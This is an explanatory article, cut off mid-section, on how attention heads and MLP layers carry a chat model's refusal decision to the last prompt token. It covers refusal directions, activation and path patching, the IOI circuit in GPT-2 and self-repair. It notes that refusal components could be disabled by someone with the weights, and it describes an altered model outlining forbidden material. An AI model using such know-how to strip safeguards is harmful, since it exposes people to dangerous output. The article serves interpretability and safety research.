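# How attention heads and MLP layers write a language model's response decision into the last prompt token

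## The last prompt position and what it means to write to it

A chat model is a language model that its developers have trained further to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. It produces its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, computing each new token from all the tokens before it. A request for help with a burglary usually produces an opening such as "I cannot", while a request for a poem produces "Sure" or "Here". That first token already makes refusal or compliance more likely, although the model may still switch from one to the other later.

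Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that pass a vector for every token through a stack of layers. A transformer predicts the first token of its answer from only the vector at the last token of the prompt. What the model computes at earlier tokens affects that prediction only if it reaches this last position. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a network's behaviour by its internal parts, therefore want to know which parts move this information there, and how many are involved. If refusal depends on only a few parts, a developer can monitor them, and an attacker with access to the weights can disable them.

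### The residual stream as a running sum

The vector at each position is called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, the vector that the model has learned for that token. Each layer then has two parts, attention and an MLP (a small feed-forward network), and each part takes in the current vector, computes an output and adds the output to the vector. In the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, the stream at position i changes in layer l like this:

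$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

The subscripts show that attention takes in the streams at all positions from 1 to i, while the MLP takes in only position i.

An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. Software usually stacks their results and multiplies the stack by one large output matrix, which hides the fact that the heads are separate. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that one can cut this matrix into a block for each head and get the same result by adding up the heads' separate outputs. They worked mostly with toy models of one or two attention layers and no MLPs, but the algebra does not depend on size. For the last position n of a model with L layers and H heads per layer,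 the final stream is

$$x_n^{(L+1)} = e_n + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} a_n^{(l,h)} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} m_n^{(l)}$$

where e is the embedding of the last token, each a is what one head added and each m is what one MLP layer added. A model with 32 layers and 32 heads in each has 1,057 terms in this sum: one embedding, 1,024 head outputs and 32 MLP outputs. To write to the last position is to supply one of these terms.

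What a component adds stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons do this. The terms also depend on one another, because a head in layer 20 computes its output from a stream that already contains what layers 1 to 19 wrote. The sum therefore shows exactly what each part added on a given prompt, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if one part were missing, so researchers also patch and ablate components.

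### How request content reaches the last position

A head does two separable jobs: it settles which positions to take information from, and it settles what to take from them and how to add it. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, write both in one compact formula, which ignores normalisation:

$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j\right)$$

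The query-key (QK) part, the matrix W_QK, compares the stream at position i with the stream at every position up to and including i. The softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one. The output-value (OV) part, the matrix W_OV, maps the stream at each source position to a vector, and the head adds the weighted average of these vectors to the stream at position i. At the last position of a prompt about burglary, a head might give most of its weight to the word "burgle", and its OV part might map the stream at that word to a vector that makes refusal more likely.

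Elhage and colleagues propose a thought experiment that separates where a head attends from what it copies. The model runs once to record all the attention weights, then runs again with the weights frozen at those values. In the second run, each head is a fixed linear map from source positions to destination. A head can therefore stop writing refusal for two unrelated reasons. Its attention weights may have moved away from the harmful words, or the vectors at those words may have changed while the weights stayed the same.

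Any difference between a harmful and a harmless request has to reach the last prompt position through an attention head. In a chat prompt, the last token is the same piece of formatting for every request, so its embedding holds no information about the request. An MLP layer at that position works only on the residual stream there. If every head added the same vector at that position for two different requests, every MLP would receive the same input and give the same output for both, and the model would predict the same first token. In some older models, the embedding also encodes the token's place in the sequence, so it can carry information about the prompt's length.

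This argument leaves open the possibility that the MLP layers at the request's own words do most of the harm recognition before any head copies the result. The information could also travel in stages, from a word of the request to an intermediate token and then to the last one, with a different head at each stage. The argument also covers only transformers. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) treats the attention output projection, W_O, as the place where a transformer writes new content into the stream. In non-attention models, it identifies the equivalent place as the output of whatever mechanism mixes information across positions.

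### The end of a chat prompt

The chat template is the formatting around a request. It marks where the user's turn begins and ends and indicates that an answer should follow. Arditi and colleagues call the template tokens after the request post-instruction tokens. The table shows, in order, the parts of a prompt for the Qwen chat models, with the special markers described in words. The request is one of the harmless instructions in Arditi and colleagues' data.

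| Piece of the prompt | Post-instruction token? | Place from the end |
|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens a turn | No | |
| The word "user" | No | |
| Line break | No | |
| "Describe two benefits of going to college" | No, this is the request | |
| Marker that closes the turn | Yes | −5 |
| Line break | Yes | −4 |
| Marker that opens a turn | Yes | −3 |
| The word "assistant" | Yes | −2 |
| Line break | Yes | −1, the last prompt position |

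These five tokens are identical on every prompt, so any difference in the residual stream at the final line break comes from earlier tokens. Other model families use slightly different templates. Gemma's has "model" where Qwen's has "assistant", and Llama-2's ends the user's turn with a short closing tag.

In an ordinary chat model, the last prompt position also predicts the first token of the answer. A reasoning model generates reasoning before it answers, so the answer's first token is predicted from a later position. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) therefore measure at the position immediately before the first visible token of the answer.

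### Two readouts of the decision

A residual stream is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and researchers use two measures to determine whether a component wrote "refusal" into it.

One is a refusal score computed from tokens. Weng and colleagues choose a set R of tokens that tend to open refusals and a set C of tokens that tend to open compliant answers. They pass a stream vector x through the model's final normalisation φ and its unembedding matrix W_U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a number, its logit z, and compare the two sets:

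$$z(x) = W_U\,\phi(x), \qquad \mathrm{score}(x) = \log\sum_{r \in R} e^{z_r(x)} - \log\sum_{c \in C} e^{z_c(x)}$$

At the final layer, this score is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. A score of 0 means that refusal openers and compliance openers are equally likely as a group, and a score of 2 means that refusal openers are about 7.4 times as likely. Arditi and colleagues use a similar score that compares the refusal tokens with all other tokens in the vocabulary. Their refusal set contains only "I" for Llama-3, as in "I cannot", and only "I" and "As" for Qwen, as in "As an AI".

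Such a score needs no generated text, but the opening of a response does not settle what follows. Arditi and colleagues show an answer from an altered Qwen model that begins with a standard refusal and then outlines the forbidden material anyway. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports related evidence from a multilingual mixture-of-experts model (a model that sends each token through only some of its sub-networks). Adding a harm-detection direction at layer 10 raised the log-probability of refusal tokens at that layer by 1.7 nats, but the effect faded within about two layers and was gone by the output. Adding the direction again at every step of generation did bring refusals back. In that model, at least, the state at the last prompt position may be only the start of the decision.

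The token score is also limited at earlier layers, where it shows what the model would predict if all later layers did nothing. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) traced the word "sorry" through the 28 blocks of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 17 saved refusals. At the response position that produces it, "sorry" was never the top-ranked token before block 22, but by block 23 it ranked first in all 17. The paper notes that this does not locate the point where the model decides. Earlier computation may have made the word almost inevitable before it ranked first.

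The other measure can work earlier. It projects the stream onto a refusal direction, and Arditi and colleagues' recipe for that direction has become the standard one. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the stream at every layer l and every post-instruction position i, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

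This difference in means yields one candidate vector for each pair of layer and position. They chose the candidate whose removal from the stream lowered refusal most on held-out harmful prompts. Adding it also had to produce refusals on harmless prompts, and removing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless prompts nearly unchanged. They excluded the last fifth of the layers because a direction from there might simply encode the token "I", and deleting it would stop the model from saying the word without affecting any decision.

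In nine of the 13 models that Arditi and colleagues studied, the best "refusal direction" came from the last prompt position. Both Llama-3 models were exceptions, with the best direction five tokens from the end, on the marker that closes the user's turn. Arditi and colleagues use the name "refusal direction" as a functional description and allow that the vector may represent something closer to "harm" or "danger".

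The readout is the dot product r̂ · x, where r̂ is the direction scaled to length one. Because the stream is the sum of all the writes to it, its projection onto r̂ equals the sum of their projections. Direct attribution therefore measures each component's contribution by projecting its output onto r̂.

### Why attribution is only approximate

The sum is exact for the raw stream, but every attention and MLP layer normalises its input first, and the model normalises once more before it computes logits. In the Qwen models this step is RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then rescales each entry by a learned factor. The result depends only on the vector's direction, as *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) notes, so doubling every write at once would not change the output.

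The divisor depends on all the writes together, so no component's contribution to the logits is independent of the others. An MLP layer that adds a large vector at right angles to the refusal direction has zero direct attribution, but if the write doubles the length of the stream, it halves the refusal component that the next layer receives. The usual remedy is to hold the divisor at the value it took on the actual prompt, which makes attribution linear again but ignores such effects. Elhage and colleagues do something similar when they fold normalisation into the neighbouring weights "up to a variable scaling".

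Weng and colleagues avoid the frozen divisor by computing the token score just before and just after each attention or MLP update and crediting the update with the change. These changes add up to the full difference between the scores of the starting embedding and the final stream. The credit depends on order, though, because the same vector added at another depth, to a stream of another length, would change the score by a different amount.

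### Total write and discriminating write

A component can write strongly towards refusal without helping the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The projections below are made up and describe a hypothetical model in which only three heads and one MLP layer write along the refusal direction at the last position.

| Component | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt | Share of harmful total | Difference | Share of gap |
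|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 1.2 | 0.1 | 34% | 1.1 | 79% |
| Head B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 17% | 0.4 | 29% |
| Head C | −0.3 | 0.0 | −9% | −0.3 | −21% |
| MLP | 2.0 | 1.8 | 57% | 0.2 | 14% |
| All four | 3.5 | 2.1 | 100% | 1.4 | 100% |

The MLP writes the most on the harmful prompt, 57% of the total, but it writes almost as much on the harmless prompt, so it supplies only 14% of the gap between the two. Head A writes far less overall but supplies 79% of the gap. Head C pushes against refusal only on the harmful prompt, so its share of the gap is negative and the positive shares add up to more than 100%.

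The MLP also contributes to the refusal. Suppose that this model refuses whenever the total exceeds 2.5. Setting the MLP's write to zero lowers the harmful prompt's total to 1.5, and the model no longer refuses. Replacing the write with its average over the two prompts, 1.9, gives a total of 3.4, and the model still refuses. The results differ because the MLP adds a roughly constant amount on both prompts, which zeroing removes and averaging keeps. The model needs that amount to reach the refusal threshold, but head A supplies most of the difference that makes it refuse one request and answer the other.

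The measures in the literature respect this distinction to varying degrees. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, subtract a component's average output on harmless prompts from its average output on harmful ones before they project, so a constant push drops out:

$$\alpha_c = \frac{r_c \cdot r^*}{\lVert r^* \rVert^2}$$

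Here r_c is the difference in means for the output of component c alone, and r* is the refusal direction at the layer where they intervene. These values sum to exactly 1 over all the components that feed that layer, so each is a share of the gap in the sense used in the table's last column. Weng and colleagues make the same correction to their token score, reasoning that an update that raises the score equally for all prompts only moves the baseline. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports each head's write onto refusal and its specificity separately.

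In the four open-weight models that Siu and colleagues examined, the MLP layers generally behaved like the invented MLP, writing towards refusal on both kinds of prompt. Several attention layers did so mainly on harmful prompts.

### Four senses of a narrow path

Whether a "narrow" or "sparse" set of components carries the decision depends on what one counts. These words can refer to four different claims. The evidence for each is different, and support for one is only weak evidence about the others.

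A path can be narrow because a few attention heads write most of the signal that distinguishes one response decision from another. This claim is about heads alone, so it could hold even in a model whose MLP layers add a great deal of their own after the heads deliver the information.

It can also be narrow because few components of any kind matter, including MLP layers. How few depends heavily on what counts as one component. Siu and colleagues treat all the heads of an attention layer as one component, so a model whose chosen layer has 14 layers below it has 29 candidates: the embedding, 14 attention layers and 14 MLP layers. Four attention layers are a small set by that count, but they contain 128 heads if each layer has 32.

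The number of dimensions used at the position is separate from the number of components that write to them. Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction is a single dimension of a residual stream that has thousands, but a thousand components could all write along it. *Talking Heads* describes similarly small channels outside safety, where language models write features into low-rank subspaces that later layers read, and identifies a three-dimensional one in GPT-2 that indexes the items of a list. "Few dimensions" can mean few directions, at any orientation in the space, or few coordinates, the individual numbers that make up the vector. A single direction can have nonzero entries in every coordinate, so Siu and colleagues, who count coordinates, are testing a stronger claim than that refusal has one direction.

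Finally, refusal may depend on only a small part of what the model represents about a request. A model might represent the kind of harm, the likely victim and whether the request is part of a story, but still refuse based on one coarse signal. Counting heads or dimensions won't show whether this is so, because dozens of heads could all write the same coarse signal, and a single head, which typically works in 64 or 128 dimensions, could write much more information.

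## Names and answer letters: how write paths are traced

Refusal is hard to trace because a harmful request and a harmless one usually differ in many words, and a model can open a refusal in several ways. Researchers developed their tracing methods on an easier decision, in which one word of the prompt changes and the model picks between two names. In the best-known case, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) combined existing methods with a new one, path patching, to trace this choice through GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers and 12 attention heads in each. GPT-2 small is old and far smaller than any current chat model, but studies of refusal still use the same methods.

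### One sentence and its counterpart

The prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right next word is "Mary". Mary is the indirect object of the second clause, so the task has the name indirect object identification, or IOI. A simple rule solves it: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. The usual score is the logit difference between the two names:

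$$\mathrm{LD} = z_{\text{Mary}} - z_{\text{John}}$$

This is a simpler version of the refusal score, with one token on each side instead of a set. Over 100,000 such prompts, Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The right name scored higher 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 small on the same task, but this is hard to compare with the 99.3% because Wang and colleagues ignored every word except the two names.

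Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" gives the counterpart, "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John". Both prompts end in "to", so the information that makes the model answer differently must reach that last position through attention heads, just as harm-related information must in a chat prompt.

### Which heads write the name

Direct attribution takes what a head h adds to the residual stream at the last position, a_h, and projects it onto the difference between the two names' unembedding vectors:

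$$d_h = \frac{1}{\sigma}\; a_h \cdot \left(W_U[\text{Mary}] - W_U[\text{John}]\right)$$

Here σ is the divisor in the final normalisation, held fixed at its value on this prompt. If a head has d_h = 1.5, its write directly shifts the logit difference by 1.5 towards Mary, not counting its effects through later components.

Wang and colleagues measured nearly the same thing by intervention. They replaced one head's write with its write on a sentence with three unrelated names, held every other head at its original output, and recomputed only the MLP layers. This captures slightly more than the projection because it includes the head's effect through the MLPs.

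Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from zero) pushed towards the right name, and Wang and colleagues named them Name Mover Heads. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 pushed against the right name, perhaps because training penalises a wrong prediction less when the model is less confident in it.

To check that the name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues first measured where these heads attend. On average, 0.59 of their attention was on the right name, and the more a head attended to a name, the more strongly it wrote that name. Wang and colleagues then passed the residual stream at various names straight through each head's output-value matrix, as if the head attended only to that name. The same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

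### Patching one component from one prompt into the other

Direct attribution gives almost no credit to a head that works by steering other heads. Activation patching measures a component's total effect, including everything that later components do in response. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model:

1. Run the clean prompt ("John gave a drink to") and save the output of every component.
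2. Run the corrupted prompt ("Mary gave a drink to") and record the logits.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, overwriting one component's output with its saved value from the clean run.

The patching effect compares the patched run (pt) with the corrupted run (∗), and the normalised recovery score divides that effect by the whole gap between the clean run (cl) and the corrupted one:

$$\text{effect} = \mathrm{LD}_{pt} - \mathrm{LD}_{*}, \qquad \text{recovery} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{pt} - \mathrm{LD}_{*}}{\mathrm{LD}_{cl} - \mathrm{LD}_{*}}$$

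Suppose the logit difference, always Mary minus John, is 3.5 on the clean prompt and −3.5 on the corrupted one. If patching one head raises it from −3.5 to −1.4, the effect is 2.1 and the recovery is 2.1/7, or 0.3. A recovery of 1 means patching that component alone restores the clean answer, and a negative recovery means patching it lowers the logit difference further.

Patching clean activations into a corrupted run tests sufficiency, while patching corrupted activations into a clean run tests necessity. The two tests can disagree. If either of two heads can deliver the name alone, patching in one head's clean activations restores the answer, but corrupting one head in the clean run leaves the answer unchanged because the other still delivers the name.

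### Working backwards with path patching

The name movers attend to Mary and not to John, so something must tell them which name to avoid. Path patching finds it by measuring the influence of one head (the sender) on a particular input of another (the receiver). Wang and colleagues did it in four steps:

1. Run the original sentence and an altered one, saving all activations from both.
2. Run the original again with every head frozen at its original output except the sender, which gets its output from the altered sentence. The MLPs recompute.
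3. Save the input that the receiver gets in this run. It can differ from the original only because of the sender.
4. Run the original once more with the receiver's input overwritten by the saved one, let everything after it recompute and measure the logit difference.

Their altered sentence used three unrelated names, as in "Alice and Bob … Carol", rather than swapping the names. This removes the clue that a name has been repeated, which a swap keeps while reversing the answer.

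The receiver's input can be its query, keys or values. The query comes from the destination position and the keys from the source positions, and together they determine where the head attends. The values are the vectors it then copies. Four heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, had a large effect on the name movers' queries. They attend from the last position to the second "John" and add a signal at the last position that keeps the name movers from attending to John. Wang and colleagues call them S-Inhibition Heads, where S stands for the subject.

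These four heads do not need to write "Mary" to decide the answer. By patching in their outputs from specially altered sentences, Wang and colleagues separated a signal about where the repeated name first stood from a signal about which name it was. The resulting logit difference was close to

$$\mathrm{LD} \approx 2.31\, S_{pos} + 0.99\, S_{tok}$$

where each S is 1 for the original signal and −1 for a reversed one, and S_tok is 0 when the name is unrelated. Position therefore mattered more than identity. Reversing both signals gave a measured difference of −3.16, so the model now preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

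Two more rounds of path patching, first to the values of the S-inhibition heads and then to the keys of the induction heads, traced the circuit back to the names. The table lists the whole circuit in the order information moves through it.

| Class | Heads | Writes at | Attends mainly to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Word after the first "John" | First "John" | Records which word came before |
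| Duplicate token | 3 | Second "John" | First "John" | Signals that the name is a repeat, and where it stood |
| Induction | 4 | Second "John" | Word after the first "John" | Gives the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Last position | Second "John" | Steers the name movers away from John |
| Name mover | 3 | Last position | "Mary" | Writes "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Last position | "Mary" | Writes against "Mary" |
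| Backup name mover | 8 | Last position | Names, in varying ways | Mostly takes over if the name movers are missing |

In total, the circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, and 17 of the heads write at the last position. The 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144, but Wang and colleagues count each head separately at each token position, and by that count the circuit is 1.1% of the total.

### How much of the behaviour the circuit recovers

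To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside it and measured the average logit difference again. With F(M) for the full model and F(C) for the circuit alone, the faithfulness score is

$$|F(M) - F(C)| = |3.56 - 3.10| = 0.46$$

The circuit keeps 87% of the full model's logit difference. However, all the MLP layers stayed in place, so this result shows only that few attention heads carry the answer, not few components overall. Knocking out the MLPs one at a time did little damage except in the first layer, but the model failed when Wang and colleagues removed all the MLPs after the first together.

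A circuit can also score well on faithfulness while leaving out heads that the model can use. A circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers, came within about 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit. Wang and colleagues therefore tested the 26-head circuit for completeness by removing the same heads from it and from the full model and checking whether the two still agreed. They agreed when the removed heads were a random subset or a whole class. But a search for the worst cases found subsets whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit must be leaving out something the model can use.

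I find their test on new sentences more persuasive than the score.

The circuit works by detecting a repeated name, so repeating the other name as well should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentions Mary again, GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When they added another mention of John instead, the error rate fell to 0.4%.

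### The choice of score and of corrupted prompt

Different versions of activation patching can give different circuits for the same behaviour. Zhang and Nanda patched the GPT-2 heads one at a time, using the name swap, and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean. When they used the probability of the right name as the score, they missed head 11.10, one of the two negative heads, which push against the right name. The corrupted prompt had already cut that probability to 0.03, so patching a head could lower it by at most 0.03. The logit difference has no lower limit, and they detected both negative heads with it. It also cancels out the effect of any head that raises all names equally. Such a head doesn't affect which name the model chooses, just as a constant push towards refusal doesn't help tell requests apart.

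Zhang and Nanda also compared the swap with corrupting a prompt by adding random noise to the embedding of the key word. After a swap, the name movers work as usual but attend to the other name. After noise, they split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. In clean prompts, they put 0.58 on the right name. Restoring the four S-inhibition heads recovered the full logit difference after a swap (1.04 on the normalised scale) but only about half after noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda think that noise puts the model into states that never occur with ordinary text, and they recommend swaps where a suitable one exists.

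Even with a swap, the results depend on which word changes. Changing the second "John" revealed only one of the three name movers, whereas changing the first "John" and "Mary" revealed all three under almost every variant. According to Zhang and Nanda, this is because each change traces different information. A refusal study that changes only the harmful verb may likewise find different heads from one that replaces the whole request.

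### What to put in place of an ablated component

An ablation needs a replacement value, and each of the common choices rests on an assumption about what "missing" means. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define them as follows, where Z(u) is the component's output on prompt u:

| Ablation | Replacement | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | A vector of zeros is a neutral input for later layers |
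| Mean | Average of Z(u) over a reference set | The average holds nothing specific to this prompt, and later layers can handle it |
| Resample | Z(u′) for another prompt u′ from the set | The other prompt lacks the information under test but is otherwise typical |

Zero ablation also removes any constant amount that later layers depend on, as it did for the MLP in the made-up example earlier. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy and used mean ablation instead. What mean ablation removes depends on the reference set. Every ordinary IOI sentence repeats a name, so averaging over those sentences would have preserved that information. They therefore averaged over sentences with three different names. Similarly, an average over harmful requests alone would preserve whatever marks a request as harmful, and ablating with it could leave refusal intact.

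An average of real activations may be a vector that no prompt produces. Resample ablation avoids this by using a real output from another prompt each time, which is why McGrath and colleagues consider it probably the most principled option. A single replacement is noisy, so they averaged the effects over 15 alternative prompts. This average generally differs from the effect of substituting the average activation.

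### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, the backup name movers in the table, had a larger direct effect after the removal. Even head 10.7, which normally pushes against the right name, began to push towards it. The name movers are the main heads that write the name in the intact model, but the ablation alone would make them seem unimportant.

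Wang and colleagues guessed that this compensation came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. McGrath and colleagues ruled that out as the general explanation by finding the same compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. On 1,209 factual prompts, they ablated one layer at a time and tracked the direct contribution of every later layer. After they removed attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's top token, also lowered it less. When they ablated middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

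Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single heads and ordinary text, in models from several families. They define self-repair as the difference between the change in the correct token's logit and the change in the head's own direct effect (DE):

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}_{head}$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

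Part of this repair needs no backup component at all. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation, and no later head or MLP responds, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}_{head}$$

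Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is then 0.3, which offsets most of the loss from ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this effect offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. In the head they studied most closely for this, zero ablation raised the ratio above 1 on every sampled token, mean ablation on 98.75% of them and resample ablation on 90.66%.

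Another part comes from MLP neurons that partly cancel what a head writes. If a head adds 1 to a logit and this causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In the final MLP layer, a few neurons often did much of the repair, but the neurons differed from prompt to prompt.

Rushing and Nanda also found that the backup heads sometimes move names on ordinary text, even when nothing has been ablated, so they probably do more than compensate for failures. One possible explanation is that many heads can do the same job, and whichever comes first also signals that the job is done. The evidence for this is mixed, since some important kinds of head, including induction heads, do not seem to have substitutes.

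A weak result from a single ablation can therefore mean that the component does little or that other parts made up for it. The size of the repair also varies greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeds the original loss, so no fixed correction will recover the true effect. Rushing and Nanda are less worried about searches for whole circuits, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and partial repair rarely hides them altogether. Removing several heads together or patching single paths gives a further check.

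### The gradient shortcut

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component, which is slow in a model with thousands of heads. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It takes the gradient of the score with respect to each component's output on the corrupted prompt, which one backward pass supplies, and multiplies it by the difference between the clean and corrupted outputs:

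$$\text{effect}_c \approx \left(a_c^{cl} - a_c^{*}\right) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{LD}}{\partial a_c}\right|_{*}$$

This treats the model as linear around the corrupted prompt, so the estimate is poor where the model is far from linear. *AtP* (2024) identifies two cases in which the method misses important components. One is saturated attention. Suppose a head attends to two positions whose scores differ by 8, so the leading position gets 99.97% of its attention. A patch that lowers the leading score by 10 would cut that attention to about 12%, but the linear estimate is a fall of only about 0.3 percentage points because the gradient at the starting point is so small. The paper's remedy is to recompute the softmax exactly and use the gradient only for what comes after it.

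In the other case, a component helps the answer along one route and hurts it along another. The two gradients nearly cancel, and a small error in either can hide a large true effect. Randomly blocking some routes during the backward pass prevents complete cancellation. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) instead scores each estimate's reliability and adds a second-order term, which accounts for curvature, only to the less reliable ones. Researchers generally use attribution patching to shortlist components, which they then patch directly.

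### Answer letters in Chinchilla 70B

The work on GPT-2 small left open whether the same methods would work in a large model. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, applied them to Chinchilla 70B, which has 80 layers of 64 heads each. They gave it multiple-choice questions with answers labelled A to D, ending in "Answer: (". The last token is again the same in every prompt, and the model has to bring the letter of the right answer to it. Smaller Chinchilla models couldn't do this. The 7-billion-parameter version chose the right letter 26% of the time, about the rate of guessing, compared with 68% for the 70-billion-parameter version.

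Lieberum and colleagues computed each component's direct effect on the correct letter and subtracted its average effect on all four letters, which excludes components that only raise the letters as a group. Of the 5,200 heads and MLP layers, 45 (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) supplied 80% of the total positive effect. Patching all 45 from a prompt with one correct answer into a prompt with a different one recovered most of the model's performance. Most of the 13 MLP layers favoured one or two particular letters.

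The most informative heads were the "correct letter" heads, which attend from the last position to the label of the right answer and copy it, much as the name movers copy a name. They also depend on head 18 of layer 24, which attends from the last position to the text of the right answer and supplies the information that the correct letter heads use in their queries. Its direct effect was small, but its total effect stood out among the 45 components. Direct attribution alone would therefore have understated its importance, as it does for a head involved in refusal in Qwen3-8B.

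Three dimensions of the correct letter heads' queries and keys were enough to preserve the heads' performance on ordinary questions. Those dimensions seemed to only partly encode an item's place in a list. When random capitals replaced A to D, the same three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the performance. A head's role on one set of prompts can therefore be a poor guide to its role on another.

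The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and when B was the right answer, almost every component's total effect was negative. Lieberum and colleagues suspected self-repair but did not establish it. They also point out that patching clean activations into a corrupted run finds a cross-section of the circuit that is enough to restore the answer, but can miss components before or after it.

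### When the model withholds the right answer

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) later used the same design to study safety, in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary results from Anthropic's interpretability team. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a set of 129 questions with two possible answers, and it got all of them right. Its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the question came after a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer. This is about what guessing would give, whereas a consistent strategy of deception would require the model to reliably choose the wrong answer.

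The model might have stopped representing the right answer as right, the heads might have failed to bring it forward, or a later layer might have reversed the choice after they did. Goel and colleagues examined these possibilities with features, which are directions in the model's activations, extracted automatically and labelled by the texts on which they are active. A "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right answer than on the wrong one in 93% of cases, but the heads that normally select the answer often attended more to the wrong one. This counts against a late reversal, because in many cases the right answer never reached the later layers.

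The interference came from the part of the heads that determines where they attend. A feature that Goel and colleagues call "refuse and redirect" was active at the query end. It is also active when the model turns down a harmful request and offers an alternative. Features for harmful phrases were active at the key end. In a typical answer-selecting head, pairing these query and key features lowered the attention score by 3.4 standard deviations relative to random pairs of features. The same query feature barely interacted with the "correct answer" feature. The heads therefore seem to attend less to the right answer because it appears with harmful content, not because it is right.

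Subtracting the "refuse and redirect" feature brought accuracy back to 93%. Subtracting it only from the queries of some middle-layer heads worked equally well, which is good evidence that the feature acts through attention. The harm features were harder to control. Reducing the main one on the right answer did not consistently restore accuracy, although strengthening it on the wrong answer raised accuracy to 81%. Goel and colleagues suggest that the model may build its assessment of harm across many layers and features before that assessment reaches "refuse and redirect", which they could switch off at a single layer.

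## Request tokens and template tokens: where harmfulness and refusal are represented

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features for harmful phrases were distinct from the "refuse and redirect" feature, and Goel and colleagues found the harm features much harder to control. Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction can't show this distinction because chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. Separating harm from refusal requires harmful requests that the model answers or harmless requests that it refuses.

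Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected such requests for three chat models: Llama-2-chat 7B, Llama-3-Instruct 8B and Qwen2-Instruct 7B. They conclude that the models represent harmfulness mainly at the last token of the request, and refusal mainly at the last post-instruction token, which is the last token of the prompt. Both positions can attend to the whole request, so the difference must come from what the model has computed by each position.

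### Refusal without the template tokens

Zhao and colleagues first compared refusal rates on AdvBench, a collection of openly harmful instructions, with and without the post-instruction tokens.

| Model | Refusals with post-instruction tokens | Refusals without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat 7B | 100.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama-3-Instruct 8B | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2-Instruct 7B | 98.0% | 81.3% |

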